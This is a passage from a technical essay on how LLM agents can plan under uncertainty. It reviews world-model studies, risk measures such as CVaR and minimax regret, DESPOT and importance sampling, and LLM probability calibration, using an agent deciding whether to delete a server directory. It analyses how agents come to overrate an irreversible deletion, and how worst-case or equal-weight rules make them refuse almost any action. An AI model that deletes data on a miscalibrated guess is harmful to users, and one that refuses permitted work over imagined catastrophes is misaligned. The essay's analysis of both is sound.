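Choosing the top-rated plan introduces a second error. Suppose the scorer rates plan i at Vᵢ = vᵢ + εᵢ, where vᵢ is the plan's true value and εᵢ is an error that averages zero. Each rating is unbiased, but the highest one tends to be too high, because a plan is more likely to come first if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that someone who takes such estimates at face value should expect the chosen plan to fall short of its rating.

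If all m plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning plan's expected error is the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution. This is 0.85 standard deviations for three plans and 1.54 for ten, and it would be 1.87 for the 20 actions that SimuRA samples if none were duplicates.

Clear differences between the plans reduce the optimizer's curse. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that with three options whose neighbors differ by one standard deviation in true value, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

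Picking an overrated plan from ten equally good ones does no harm unless the agent then compares it with an option whose value it knows well, such as quarantine or asking a person. An agent that imagines ten ways to delete the directory and takes the most promising one will tend to overrate deletion relative to leaving the files alone. An agent like WAC, which asks for new candidates until one passes a threshold, has the same problem, because each new candidate is another chance for an overestimate to pass. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on decision trees, discusses this effect when the payoffs are only estimates. Longer plans can make it worse, because a planner that picks the best estimate at several points in a tree can pick an overestimate at each.

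### Plans that worked only in the model

The board game Diplomacy shows both problems in practice. Seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect together. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LLMs as world models for the game in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, at low reasoning effort, and fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 recorded moves. The game engine, a program that applies the rules exactly, supplied the correct answers.

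Most tests had two conditions. In one, the world model received every player's orders. In the other, it received only the agent's own, which is all an agent would normally know in advance. Qwen3-8B predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1% of the time with all the orders and 20.8% of the time with only the agent's. Training on 320,000 moves raised these figures to 93.8% and 24.4%, so more data helped the model learn the rules but did little to help it predict what the other players would do.

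Errors also built up over several moves. With all orders given, Qwen3-8B got the fifth board exactly right 68.8% of the time when it started from the true fourth board, but only 13.2% of the time when it built on its own predictions. Five independent steps at 68.8% would give 15%, which is close to the measured result. The same calculation overestimates Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, giving 12% when the result was 5.6%. With only the agent's own orders, no model got the fifth board exactly right in 500 attempts.

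Ni and colleagues then had an agent play ten phases of the game inside each world model and replayed its orders in the engine. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centers, the territories that count toward victory, as it had at the start. Playing directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of 500 games. The table gives success rates in percent.

| World model | Own orders known: in the model | Own orders known: replayed | All orders known: in the model | All orders known: replayed |
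|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8 | 41.2 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0 | 38.0 | 18.2 | 34.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 41.4 |

With only the agent's orders, plans succeeded about twice as often inside the fine-tuned models as they did in the engine. The optimizer's curse can't explain this, because the agent followed one fixed policy and never chose among rival plans. The same policy won 65.0% of games against real opponents and 82.8% against imagined ones, which suggests that the models imagined opponents who were too easy to beat. The further drop to about 41% has another cause. The agent had written its orders for imagined boards, and in the replay it couldn't adapt them when the real board turned out differently. (GPT-6-Luna's 18.2% is low because its imagined games often broke down before the end, which counted as failure.)

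The curse does seem to appear in a separate test. At each movement phase, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders and chose the set with the best predicted board. When the world model was given everyone's orders, more candidates led to better results, and a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 moves was nearly as useful as the engine. When it was given only the agent's orders, the agent gained almost nothing. As the number of candidates increased to 32, the predicted gain for the chosen orders kept rising, but the real gain didn't.

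Another test helps explain why comparisons went wrong. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board. Given only the agent's orders, the fine-tuned models still predicted a difference in 52% to 60% of cases, compared with about 30% when given every player's orders. A model that has to predict the opponents' orders may predict different ones for each candidate action, and the agent then attributes the resulting difference to its own action.

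The opponents in these games were copies of one fixed program, so the numbers may not carry over to people or to other settings. But a file server also has other actors. Whether it is safe to delete `backup-old` depends on what colleagues and scheduled jobs will do tonight, which the agent can't predict from its own command.

### Keeping the errors small

A shorter horizon leaves fewer steps at which a prediction can fail, but the rollout may end before the damage appears, for instance before the nightly report runs. An agent can look that far ahead in fewer steps by predicting the distant outcome directly. Ni and colleagues tested this on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Their fine-tuned models correctly predicted the direction of a price over 24 hours 59% of the time with a single forecast, and 56% to 57% of the time by chaining hourly ones, again knowing only the agent's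 own orders. GPT-6-Luna did much worse with the single forecast, so the method doesn't suit every model. For the server, the agent could predict whether any job will have failed by morning instead of simulating each command until then.

Replanning after every real step also limits the damage, because each new observation replaces a prediction. This is presumably much of why the Diplomacy agent did better in the engine than in the replays. Replanning doesn't help after a permanent deletion, so the first rollout has to be good enough.

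An ensemble is a set of world models that predict the same outcome separately. If their errors are independent, averaging n predictions divides the standard deviation of the error by √n, so using four models halves both that standard deviation and the expected overestimate of the winning option. Disagreement among the models is also a sign that a rollout has gone further than they can predict. Running one model several times helps less, because it averages out random variation but not mistakes the model makes every time. Different LLMs trained on similar text probably share many mistakes too.

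Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to shrink the estimates toward what is normal for plans of that kind. If true values are spread around an average μ with variance τ², and the error of an estimate V has variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

E[v ∣ V] = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) (V − μ)

Suppose plans of this kind are worth 0.5 on average. The scorer gives deletion 0.9 and quarantine 0.8, but the agent can predict the results of quarantine far more reliably. If the error variance is 3τ² for deletion and τ²/3 for quarantine, the adjusted values are 0.6 and 0.725, so quarantine ranks higher. If every plan has the same error variance, shrinking doesn't change their order, but it still gives the agent a less extreme value to compare with doing nothing. The method needs a realistic average and accurate estimates of the error variances, which an agent can get only by comparing its earlier predictions with what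 happened.

### An exact simulator that agents used badly

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make good use of simulation when its predictions are always right. They used nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try an action in the copy and see the true result before acting for real. In one condition the agents could choose whether to use the simulator, in another they didn't know about it, and in a third they had to use it before acting.

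Optional access lowered average success for six of the nine models and left one unchanged. Llama-4-Maverick fell the most, from 35% to 27%, and GPT-4o fell from 40% to 36%. The paper's abstract puts the decline at up to 5%, which is less than some of these averages show. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained, by one and two points respectively. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake, so a capable model could benefit on some tasks. Agents did worse when forced to simulate than when they could choose.

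The models also differed widely in how often they simulated. Llama-4-Maverick called the simulator at least once in nearly every task, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 7% of them. In a separate set of tests, the models answered questions about images and could call a video generator for another view. Use there was sometimes below 1%, and GPT-5 never called the generator. How often a model simulated had little to do with whether simulation helped, since Llama-4-Maverick used it the most and its performance fell the most.

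Qian and colleagues estimate that the agents misused about 15% of the rollouts. Some agents planned repeatedly without acting. Others misread the result, or simulated only the action they already favored and took the outcome as confirmation. The team recommends simulating several competing guesses and comparing them. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but this may be partly because agents call the simulator more on harder tasks.

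Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real one does. An agent that simulates freely can therefore run out of turns, and the agents evidently didn't account for this well. The models are also old by now, and nobody had trained them to use such a tool.

### Training a model to decide when to plan

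*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, May 2026), from the SimuRA team, describes SR²AM, a system that learns when to simulate. At each turn, a component called the configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue the current one or act without planning. A plan contains a description of the current situation and a rollout from it. The configurator, planner and world model are all parts of the text that one LLM writes before it acts.

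To train the main 30-billion-parameter version, Deng and colleagues collected problem-solving records from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. A second LLM marked the steps where planning was necessary and wrote out the plan that the reasoning implied. The team cut plans for web searches to at most two steps because search results are hard to foresee. They trained the model first with supervised learning on 10,787 of these examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format.

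Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web search, SR²AM answered 71.3% of questions correctly on the first try. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, scored 73.2% with the same tools. MiroThinker, an agent of about SR²AM's size, scored 74.2% but used twice as many reasoning tokens. SR²AM used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than the stronger agents in its size class.

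Reinforcement learning increased how far ahead the model planned more than how often it planned. The average planning horizon grew by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by 2.0 percentage points. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9%. The trained model still planned on about 86% of its turns, usually one step ahead, so it skips planning less often than the idea of a configurator might suggest.

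The configurator's own contribution looks small. Deng and colleagues removed parts of the design before the reinforcement learning stage and tested each version on 330 questions, three times each:

| Version | Correct on first try, % | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 66.6 | 4,925 |
| Plans at every turn | 65.2 | 5,451 |
| Plans without predicted states | 65.2 | 4,602 |
| No limit on web plans | 65.3 | 4,829 |
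| Plans only, no free-form reasoning | 46.8 | 1,188 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's original reasoning | 65.3 | 3,844 |

Letting the model skip planning saved about 10% of the tokens and raised the score by 1.4 points, a difference of 14 runs out of 990 that could be chance. A model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning with no added plans scored 1.3 points lower than the full design and used fewer tokens.

The evidence for the structure is stronger during reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of SR²AM alongside Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, which reasoned without that structure. After 400 steps, SR²AM solved 56.2% of problems, compared with 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, and used 34.1% fewer tokens. However, SR²AM started with an advantage because it had already learned from supervised examples. When the team trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same number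 of examples from the same teacher model, one with the structure and one without, the structured copy scored 1.2 to 3.5 points higher.

SR²AM doesn't calculate the value of a computation. Its reward doesn't penalize token use, and it first learned when to plan from another LLM's judgments. Deng and colleagues also didn't test the configurator's decisions separately, for example by checking in hindsight whether a plan had been needed. The tasks let the agent search, read pages and run code in a sandbox, so wrongly skipping a plan could make it fail a task but couldn't make it delete live data. In the full-disk example, a check is worth running because deleting live data scores −100, but SR²AM's training didn't teach it to plan more carefully before a step it couldn't undo.

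## Weighting the simulated futures

The weight an agent gives each imagined future can determine which action it takes. Suppose the agent considers three scenarios for `backup-old`. The payoffs are made up, and those for quarantine include a penalty for the space it takes up on the second disk.

| | Nobody uses it | A nightly job needs it | It is the only copy of live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
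| Delete now | 10 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Quarantine | 5 | −5 | −5 |

The low cost of quarantine in the two bad scenarios assumes that somebody misses the files before the week is over.

### Five rules for one choice

The agent can use this table to choose an action in several ways. In the formulas below, p(s) is the probability of scenario s, u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in s, and best(s) is the highest payoff available in s. Qₐ(t) is the t-quantile of a's payoffs, counting from the worst, and σ(a) is their standard deviation.

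| Rule | Score of action a | Delete | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σₛ p(s) u(a, s) | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| Worst case | minₛ u(a, s) | −1,000 | −5 |
| Minimax regret (lowest score wins) | maxₛ [best(s) − u(a, s)] | 995 | 5 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), α = 5% | (1/α) ∫₀ᵅ Qₐ(t) dt | −280 | −5 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the spread, λ = 1 | Σₛ p(s) u(a, s) − λσ(a) | −106.8 | 2.3 |

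All five favor quarantine here, but they need different information and go wrong in different ways.

Expected value needs a credible probability for every scenario and payoffs on a common scale. It is very sensitive to small probabilities of large losses. The 1% scenario alone lowers the value of deletion by 10 points. If the agent never thinks of that scenario and adds its 1% to "nobody uses it", the expected value is 5.6 for deletion and 4.6 for quarantine, so the agent deletes the directory. The other four rules still favor quarantine, because the loss in the nightly job scenario is large enough by itself. If the agent overlooks the job as well, every rule in the table favors deletion.

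The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, which makes its choices very cautious. Suppose the agent has a third option, clearing some temporary files, which is worth 1 in every scenario. A worst-case agent would choose it over quarantine, because quarantine's worst case is −5, even though quarantine has an expected value of 4.5. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make the same point about self-driving cars: a car whose goal was to never crash would never leave the garage. The rule also depends heavily on which scenarios are included. If someone adds a scenario in which the second disk fails during the move and destroys the files, quarantine's worst case falls to −1,000 too, however unlikely the failure is.

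Regret is the difference between what an action earns in a scenario and what the best available action would have earned there. A minimax-regret agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. This rule also needs no probabilities, but it counts missed gains as well as losses. With the temporary files as a third option, the largest regret is 6 for quarantine and 9 for clearing the temporary files, so the agent chooses quarantine. The rule's weakness is that the choice can depend on an option the agent would never take. If an administrator forbids deleting the directory, the largest regret stays at 6 for quarantine but falls to 4 for clearing the temporary files, so the agent switches to clearing the temporary files.

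CVaR is the average payoff in the worst share α of outcomes. For deletion, the worst 5% consists of the nightly-job and only-copy outcomes, so CVaR is (0.04 × −100 + 0.01 × −1,000) / 0.05 = −280. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious. At 100%, CVaR equals the expected value, and as α shrinks toward zero, it approaches the worst case. An older measure, value at risk, gives only the payoff at the edge of that worst share. For deletion at the 5% level, this is a gain of 10, because losses occur exactly 5% of the time. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines.

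CVaR is also the lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions, an interpretation that *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes for a wider class of rules called coherent risk measures. At 5%, the set contains every distribution that raises no scenario's probability more than twentyfold. The worst of these for deletion gives the nightly job scenario a probability of 80% and the only copy scenario 20%, and its expected value is again −280. Using CVaR at 5% therefore also protects an agent against scenario probabilities up to 20 times too low.

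Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is easy to compute, but it penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones. For example, one plan might always earn 5, while another earns 5 in 99% of cases and 105 in the rest. The second plan is never worse, yet its mean is 6 and its standard deviation is almost 10, so with λ = 1 it scores about −4 and ranks below the first, which scores 5.

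This violates monotonicity, one of six conditions that Majumdar and Pavone propose for any sensible measure of risk. Monotonicity means that if one plan costs no more than another in every outcome, it must not count as riskier. Majumdar and Pavone think of risk as the size of the deposit an agency should demand before a robot may operate. Expected cost, worst case and CVaR all meet the six conditions, so the conditions rule out some measures but don't settle how cautious the agent should be.

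### How often random rollouts miss a disaster

A planner that can't list every scenario usually draws them at random. If the agent simulates the deletion 20 times, drawing each scenario at its true probability, it has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of missing the 1% scenario in which it deletes the only copy. It misses both that scenario and the nightly job 36% of the time, and all 20 rollouts then end in success. Even 300 rollouts miss the 1% scenario about 5% of the time. If one rollout in 20 does delete the only copy and the other 19 succeed, the average is about −40, which is far too low.

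*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the general formula. When a planner estimates a small probability p from m random samples, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1 / √(m p)

The agent needs about 10,000 rollouts to estimate a 1% risk to within a tenth of its size. An LLM agent that writes each rollout in words can't practically run that many before every command. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes the same difficulty in Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by averaging simulations.

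### Planning over sampled scenarios

POMCP is a tree search of this kind for agents that can't see the full state of the world. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, represent the agent's belief state as a collection of particles, each of which is one fully specified way the world could be. If the agent holds 1,000 particles for the server, about 10 should describe a server on which `backup-old` is the only copy of live data. The planner then works as follows:

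1. It draws a particle at random and starts a rollout from it.
2. While the rollout stays inside the search tree, the planner picks the action with the highest value of V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)). V(ha) is the average result so far of taking action a after history h, and N counts visits. The term with c is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried.
3. When the rollout leaves the tree, a simple policy, such as choosing at random, takes over. The planner adds one node to the tree and updates the averages along the path.
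4. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average and observes what really happens.
5. The agent keeps only the branch that matches this action and observation. The particles in that branch become its new belief state.

POMCP needs only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward, and it can run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. Silver and Veness prove that its search finds the best policy in the limit if the belief state is correct. But if only 100 particles represent the belief state, there is a 37% chance that none of them represents a scenario with a 1% probability, and then no rollout will start from that scenario, however many the agent runs.

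DESPOT, by Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, draws all its luck in advance. A scenario here is a starting state plus a sequence of random numbers φ₁, φ₂, …, one for each step. A deterministic simulator g turns a state, an action and one random number into the next state and observation:

(s′, z′) = g(s, a, φ)

The DESPOT planner draws K scenarios and tests every sequence of actions in each. In one scenario, the directory might be the only copy and a colleague might ask for it on Wednesday. DESPOT would try both deletion and quarantine in that scenario. Using the same scenarios for every candidate action helps avoid false differences between them, like those in the Diplomacy tests.

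DESPOT also shrinks the search tree. A full tree of depth D grows with |A|ᴰ|Z|ᴰ, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of possible observations. DESPOT's tree grows with |A|ᴰK, where K is the number of sampled scenarios. With three actions, ten observations and a depth of four, the first expression equals 810,000, while the second equals 40,500 if 500 scenarios are used.

A plan can also fit the sampled scenarios too closely. With enough branches, it can contain a special response to every accident in the sample and still do badly in others. DESPOT therefore looks for the plan π that maximizes

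V̂(π) − λ|π|

where V̂(π) is the plan's average result over the K scenarios and |π| is the number of decision points in it. (This λ penalizes complexity, not spread.) Ye and colleagues prove that if a small plan is nearly optimal, the number of scenarios they need grows only a little faster than the size of that plan. If the agent then meets an observation that appeared in none of its scenarios, it falls back on a default policy. For a file server, a sensible default would be to stop and ask.

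Ye and colleagues contrast this with hindsight optimization, which finds the best plan for each scenario separately and averages the results. For the directory, this gives 10 when nobody uses the files and −5 otherwise, for an average of 9.25. No plan in the table averages more than 4.5, because the agent has to act without knowing which scenario it is in.

### Drawing disasters on purpose

DESPOT still draws its scenarios at their natural frequency, so it can miss rare ones. Importance sampling draws the dangerous scenarios more often and then corrects for having done so. If the planner draws scenario s with probability q(s) when its true probability is p(s), it multiplies the result by the weight p(s)/q(s). The estimate of an action's value from n draws is

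V̂(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ u(a, sᵢ) p(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ)

which is correct on average as long as q leaves out no scenario that matters. Without the weights, the agent would act as if disasters were common.

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds this to DESPOT and derives the best q, which draws each state in proportion to its probability times √(E[v]² + Var[v]), where v is the total reward from that state. The payoffs of deleting `backup-old` are fixed within each scenario, so this is the probability times the size of the payoff, which gives 9.5, 4 and 10. The planner should draw the unused directory about 40% of the time, the nightly job 17% and the only copy 43%. After reweighting, each rollout counts as either +23.5 or −23.5, and the average is still −4.5. With 20 rollouts, the standard error falls from 22.9 to 5.2. Ordinary sampling would need about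 20 times as many rollouts to be as precise.

Luo and colleagues tested their planner on a problem much like this one. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and it is behind the right-hand door only 1% of the time. Opening a safe door earns 10 points, but opening the right-hand door when the tiger is there loses 10,000. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen, which gives the correct answer 85% of the time. The new planner sampled the tiger behind the right-hand door 60% of the time and was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while plain DESPOT did not get as close with 500. In a simulated minefield where stepping on a mine lost 1,000 points, importance sampling raised the average score from about −11 to −3.5. It made little difference in a task without rare disasters.

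To draw a disaster more often, though, the planner must first identify it as possible and estimate roughly how bad it is. Luo and colleagues did this by running 50,000 simulations per task in advance. An LLM agent could do something similar by directly prompting its world model to predict what would happen if the directory were the only copy, then giving that outcome a weight of 1%. The reweighted estimate will be wrong if the 1% is wrong.

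### A plan that works in every sample

POMCP and DESPOT average over the scenarios they draw. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi developed for engineering design, looks for the best plan that works in all of them. Campi and Calafiore, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, ask how many random scenarios a designer needs so that the plan also works in nearly all the scenarios nobody drew. In a later, tighter form, which Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, present, the answer is

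N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d)

d is the number of quantities the designer can adjust, and ε is the share of scenarios in which the plan may fail. The bound holds unless the sample is unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most β. With ten adjustable quantities, ε = 1% and β = 0.0001, the original formula required 12,459 scenarios and the later one requires 3,843. Lowering β to one in ten billion raises the later formula's requirement only to 6,606, because the formula depends on β only through its logarithm.

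Suppose the agent has to decide how long to keep quarantined files, and it has records of how long people took to come back for files in past cases. The scenario approach sets the period to the longest delay on record. Because the period is the only quantity to adjust, the exact condition behind the formula becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. With 90 records, the agent can be 99% confident that this period covers at least 95% of such cases.

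The method's great strength is that nobody needs to know how the delays are distributed. However, the records must be independent draws from the same process that will produce future cases. If a single outage sent 30 people back for their files in the same week, the agent learns little more from those 30 records than from one. The theorem also requires a convex problem, which means roughly that a mixture of two acceptable plans is acceptable too. A yes-or-no choice between deletion and quarantine doesn't meet that condition. Finally, the bound limits only how often the plan fails, so the failures it permits could all involve irreplaceable files.

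Campi and Calafiore suggest a simpler check on fresh samples for a plan the agent has already settled on. By a standard inequality, 738 independent samples are enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If an LLM generates the samples, though, the estimate applies only to the kinds of scenarios the LLM generates, not to real conditions.

### Asking a language model for the weights

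All these sampling methods need scenarios that appear with the right frequencies, or at least known frequencies. An LLM agent on an unfamiliar server usually has no source of such scenarios. It can prompt the LLM to estimate how likely each scenario is, or sample many scenarios from the LLM and count how often each one appears.

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that asks an LLM for likelihoods. The LLM lists factors that could affect the outcome, gives a few plausible values for each, and rates every value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed table converts the ratings to numbers, which DeLLMa uses to draw scenarios, choosing a value for each factor separately. The LLM then ranks small batches of scenario-action pairs by how well they serve the user's goal, and a statistical model converts the rankings into utilities. DeLLMa picks the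 action with the highest average utility.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 problems about which fruit would earn a farmer the most the following year, and on 120 about which stock to buy. It chose correctly far more often than direct prompting did. The probabilities seem to have added little for two of the three models. When the researchers gave every value equal weight, GPT-4 got two fewer fruit problems right (58.3% instead of 60.0%), Gemini 1.5 also got two fewer, and Claude 3 got ten fewer. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from laying out the scenarios and comparing them.

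Choosing the wrong fruit isn't catastrophic, but an agent that used equal weights would refuse almost any action for which it could imagine a disaster. In the directory example, equal weights give deletion a value of −363 and quarantine −1.7, so the agent would clear the temporary files instead.

DeLLMa also treats its factors as independent, which can make the worst combinations seem less likely than they are. Suppose 5% of old directories are still in use and 5% have no other copy. If these facts are unrelated, 0.25% of the directories are in use and have no other copy. If the same directories make up both groups, the figure is 5%, and the danger is 20 times as great.

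The verbal scale also causes problems. An LLM might call both a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance "very unlikely", even though quarantine has the higher expected value at 1% and deletion does at 0.01%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that LLMs put probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them higher numbers, and that larger models don't reliably fix this. If an LLM chooses its words the same way, it will say "very unlikely" about risks that a person would describe more strongly, and converting its words to numbers with a dictionary based on human usage will underestimate those risks. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how LLMs put numerical risks into words and found that raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, improved the choice of words but made it less consistent.

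### How good the stated probabilities are

A forecaster is well calibrated if events that it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bins by their stated probability:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, p̄_b is their average, ȳ_b is the share of the forecast events that happened, and N is the total number of forecasts. In DeLLMa, GPT-4's forecasts had an error of 0.062 and Claude 3's had an error of 0.142. GPT-4's error, about six percentage points, is larger than the 5% combined probability of the two dangerous scenarios for `backup-old`.

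Ordinary training doesn't ensure that these numbers are reliable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither predicting the next word nor learning from human preferences requires a model's stated probability to match how often it is right. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that LLMs mostly express confidence between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of five. An agent that states risks only in multiples of five can't state a 1% risk. If it rounds the risk of deleting the only copy down to 0%, the expected value of deletion is 5.6. If it rounds up to 5%, the expected value is −44.9.

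Xiong and colleagues reduced the error by asking for several possible answers with a probability for each. *Hearsay or Fact?* also reports that when Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four possible answers, its calibration improved on two sets of questions and worsened on a third.

Current models forecast better when they can look things up. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave agents 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026, and let them search only material from before that date. The five best agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 57 to 58 on an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The leading agents were about as accurate as the betting site Polymarket on 54 questions that also had a price there. But on about a quarter of all questions, the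 agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

How much an agent gained from searching depended closely on how many pages it read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but with search it read less than one page per question and gained little. Two models trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities answered without searching and scored close to the constant forecast. An agent checking whether anything reads `backup-old` will probably learn more from the server's logs than from refining its own probability estimate.

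Even good results on such tests would be weak evidence that forecasts of rare disasters are accurate. If all 287 questions had been about events with a 1% chance, only about three of those events would have happened. A test of that size can't show whether a stated 1% should be 0.5% or 2%, a difference that matters for deletion.

Two further findings suggest that LLMs may be overconfident when they simulate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than a forecast from base rates. In the Polymarket part of their study, Ni and colleagues found that the prompted GPT-6 models overestimated the chance that a price would stay the same, and that the error grew with the horizon. An agent with that bias on a file server would expect little to change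 overnight and give the nightly job too little weight. A small model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on past trades matched the true frequency of unchanged prices at every horizon they tested, so training on a system's own logs may help.

### When the imagined futures are all alike

Scenarios can be weighted by counting how often each one is sampled instead of asking the LLM for a number, but this works only if the LLM produces different futures at realistic rates, and LLMs often repeat themselves. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), half of the 20,000 machine-written stories in one experiment contained a lighthouse. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models produced words for an open-ended creativity test, and each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model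 families.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work that traces the problem to training. According to Liu, whom it cites, a model's answers stay diverse after it learns from example answers but lose that diversity when developers then train it on preferences between answers. After that stage, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. More random sampling would not fully fix this, because the cause lay in what the model had learned.

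These studies concern stories, words and factual questions, and an LLM's simulated server failures may be more varied than its outputs on those tasks. If they aren't, the calculation for 300 rollouts is too optimistic. An LLM that produces the only-copy scenario in one rollout out of 1,000, when the real risk is one in 100, will miss it in 74% of batches of 300. Mixing several LLMs helps less if they all overproduce the same scenarios.

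Prompting directly for variety is probably more effective than drawing more samples. DeLLMa's grid does this to some extent. With three factors and three values each, it covers 27 combinations, including ones the LLM would rarely write unprompted. The agent still needs weights for these combinations, but it no longer relies on random sampling to produce them.

### Probabilities or caution

Unreliable probabilities are still useful to an agent. Without them, it has to treat a one-in-a-billion danger like a one-in-a-hundred danger, and an LLM can invent a catastrophe for almost any command. Robust rules, which stress bad outcomes, also require judgment, because somebody has to choose the 5% in CVaR or decide which scenarios are serious enough for a worst-case list. If an agent makes thousands of similar decisions and can bear each loss, expected value is a good guide to its average result,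 and its logs will eventually supply real frequencies.

Deleting `backup-old` is a harder case, because the choice depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate from past records. An agent that has safely deleted 300 similar directories still can't confidently rule out a 1% risk of loss per deletion, since at that rate it would have had a clean record about 5% of the time. Safe deletions elsewhere also don't make up for a permanent loss to the person whose files are gone. A rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight is easier to defend here than an expected value calculated from a probability the LLM made up.

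An agent that can't justify a single probability may still be able to justify a range. It can then compare actions by their worst expected value over all the distributions it considers possible, an approach Majumdar and Pavone describe as distributional robustness. Suppose the chance that the directory is the only copy is between 0.05% and 2%, and the nightly job stays at 4%. As that chance rises from 0.05% to 2%, the expected value of deletion falls from 5.1 to −14.6, and that of quarantine falls from 4.6 to 4.4. The agent would therefore choose quarantine, which is worth half a point less than deletion at the low end of the range but 19 points more at the high end.

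Caution has little downside in this example because the agent can quarantine the directory. If the second disk were full, the agent would have to choose between deleting the directory and letting the first disk fill up, which could stop the server. Both options would have a terrible worst case, so the agent would need at least a rough idea of which worst case was more likely, or a person to decide.

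## Finding the assumptions that would break a plan

When an agent can't reliably estimate the probability of a danger, it can often check for the danger directly. In a brittleness check, the agent lists its plan's assumptions, identifies which ones would change its choice if they were false, and tests those first. The plan to delete `backup-old` assumes that no job reads the files, that another copy exists, that the path leads to the directory the agent inspected, and that the directory holds 40 GB. The agent needn't measure the size, because deletion would free enough space even if the directory held only 30 GB. It should check for another copy, because if none exists, it should quarantine the directory instead.

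*NAQD Env* (2026) shows one way to record such a list. In this benchmark, a language model judges whether prepared actions should still go ahead. Each action comes with its premises, which are the facts or permissions it depends on, and with the impediments that must be absent. A premise can be derived from another premise, and it fails if its source fails. "Unused backup" is a derived premise because the agent inferred it from a name and some dates, and it is no more reliable than they are.

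### How likely the danger would have to be

Break-even analysis asks how likely a danger would have to be before the choice changes. Take the payoffs from the previous section, keep the chance of the nightly job at 0.04, and let p be the chance that the directory is the only copy of live data. The expected values are

E[delete] = 10(0.96 − p) − 100(0.04) − 1,000p = 5.6 − 1,010p

E[quarantine] = 5(0.96 − p) − 5(0.04) − 5p = 4.6 − 10p

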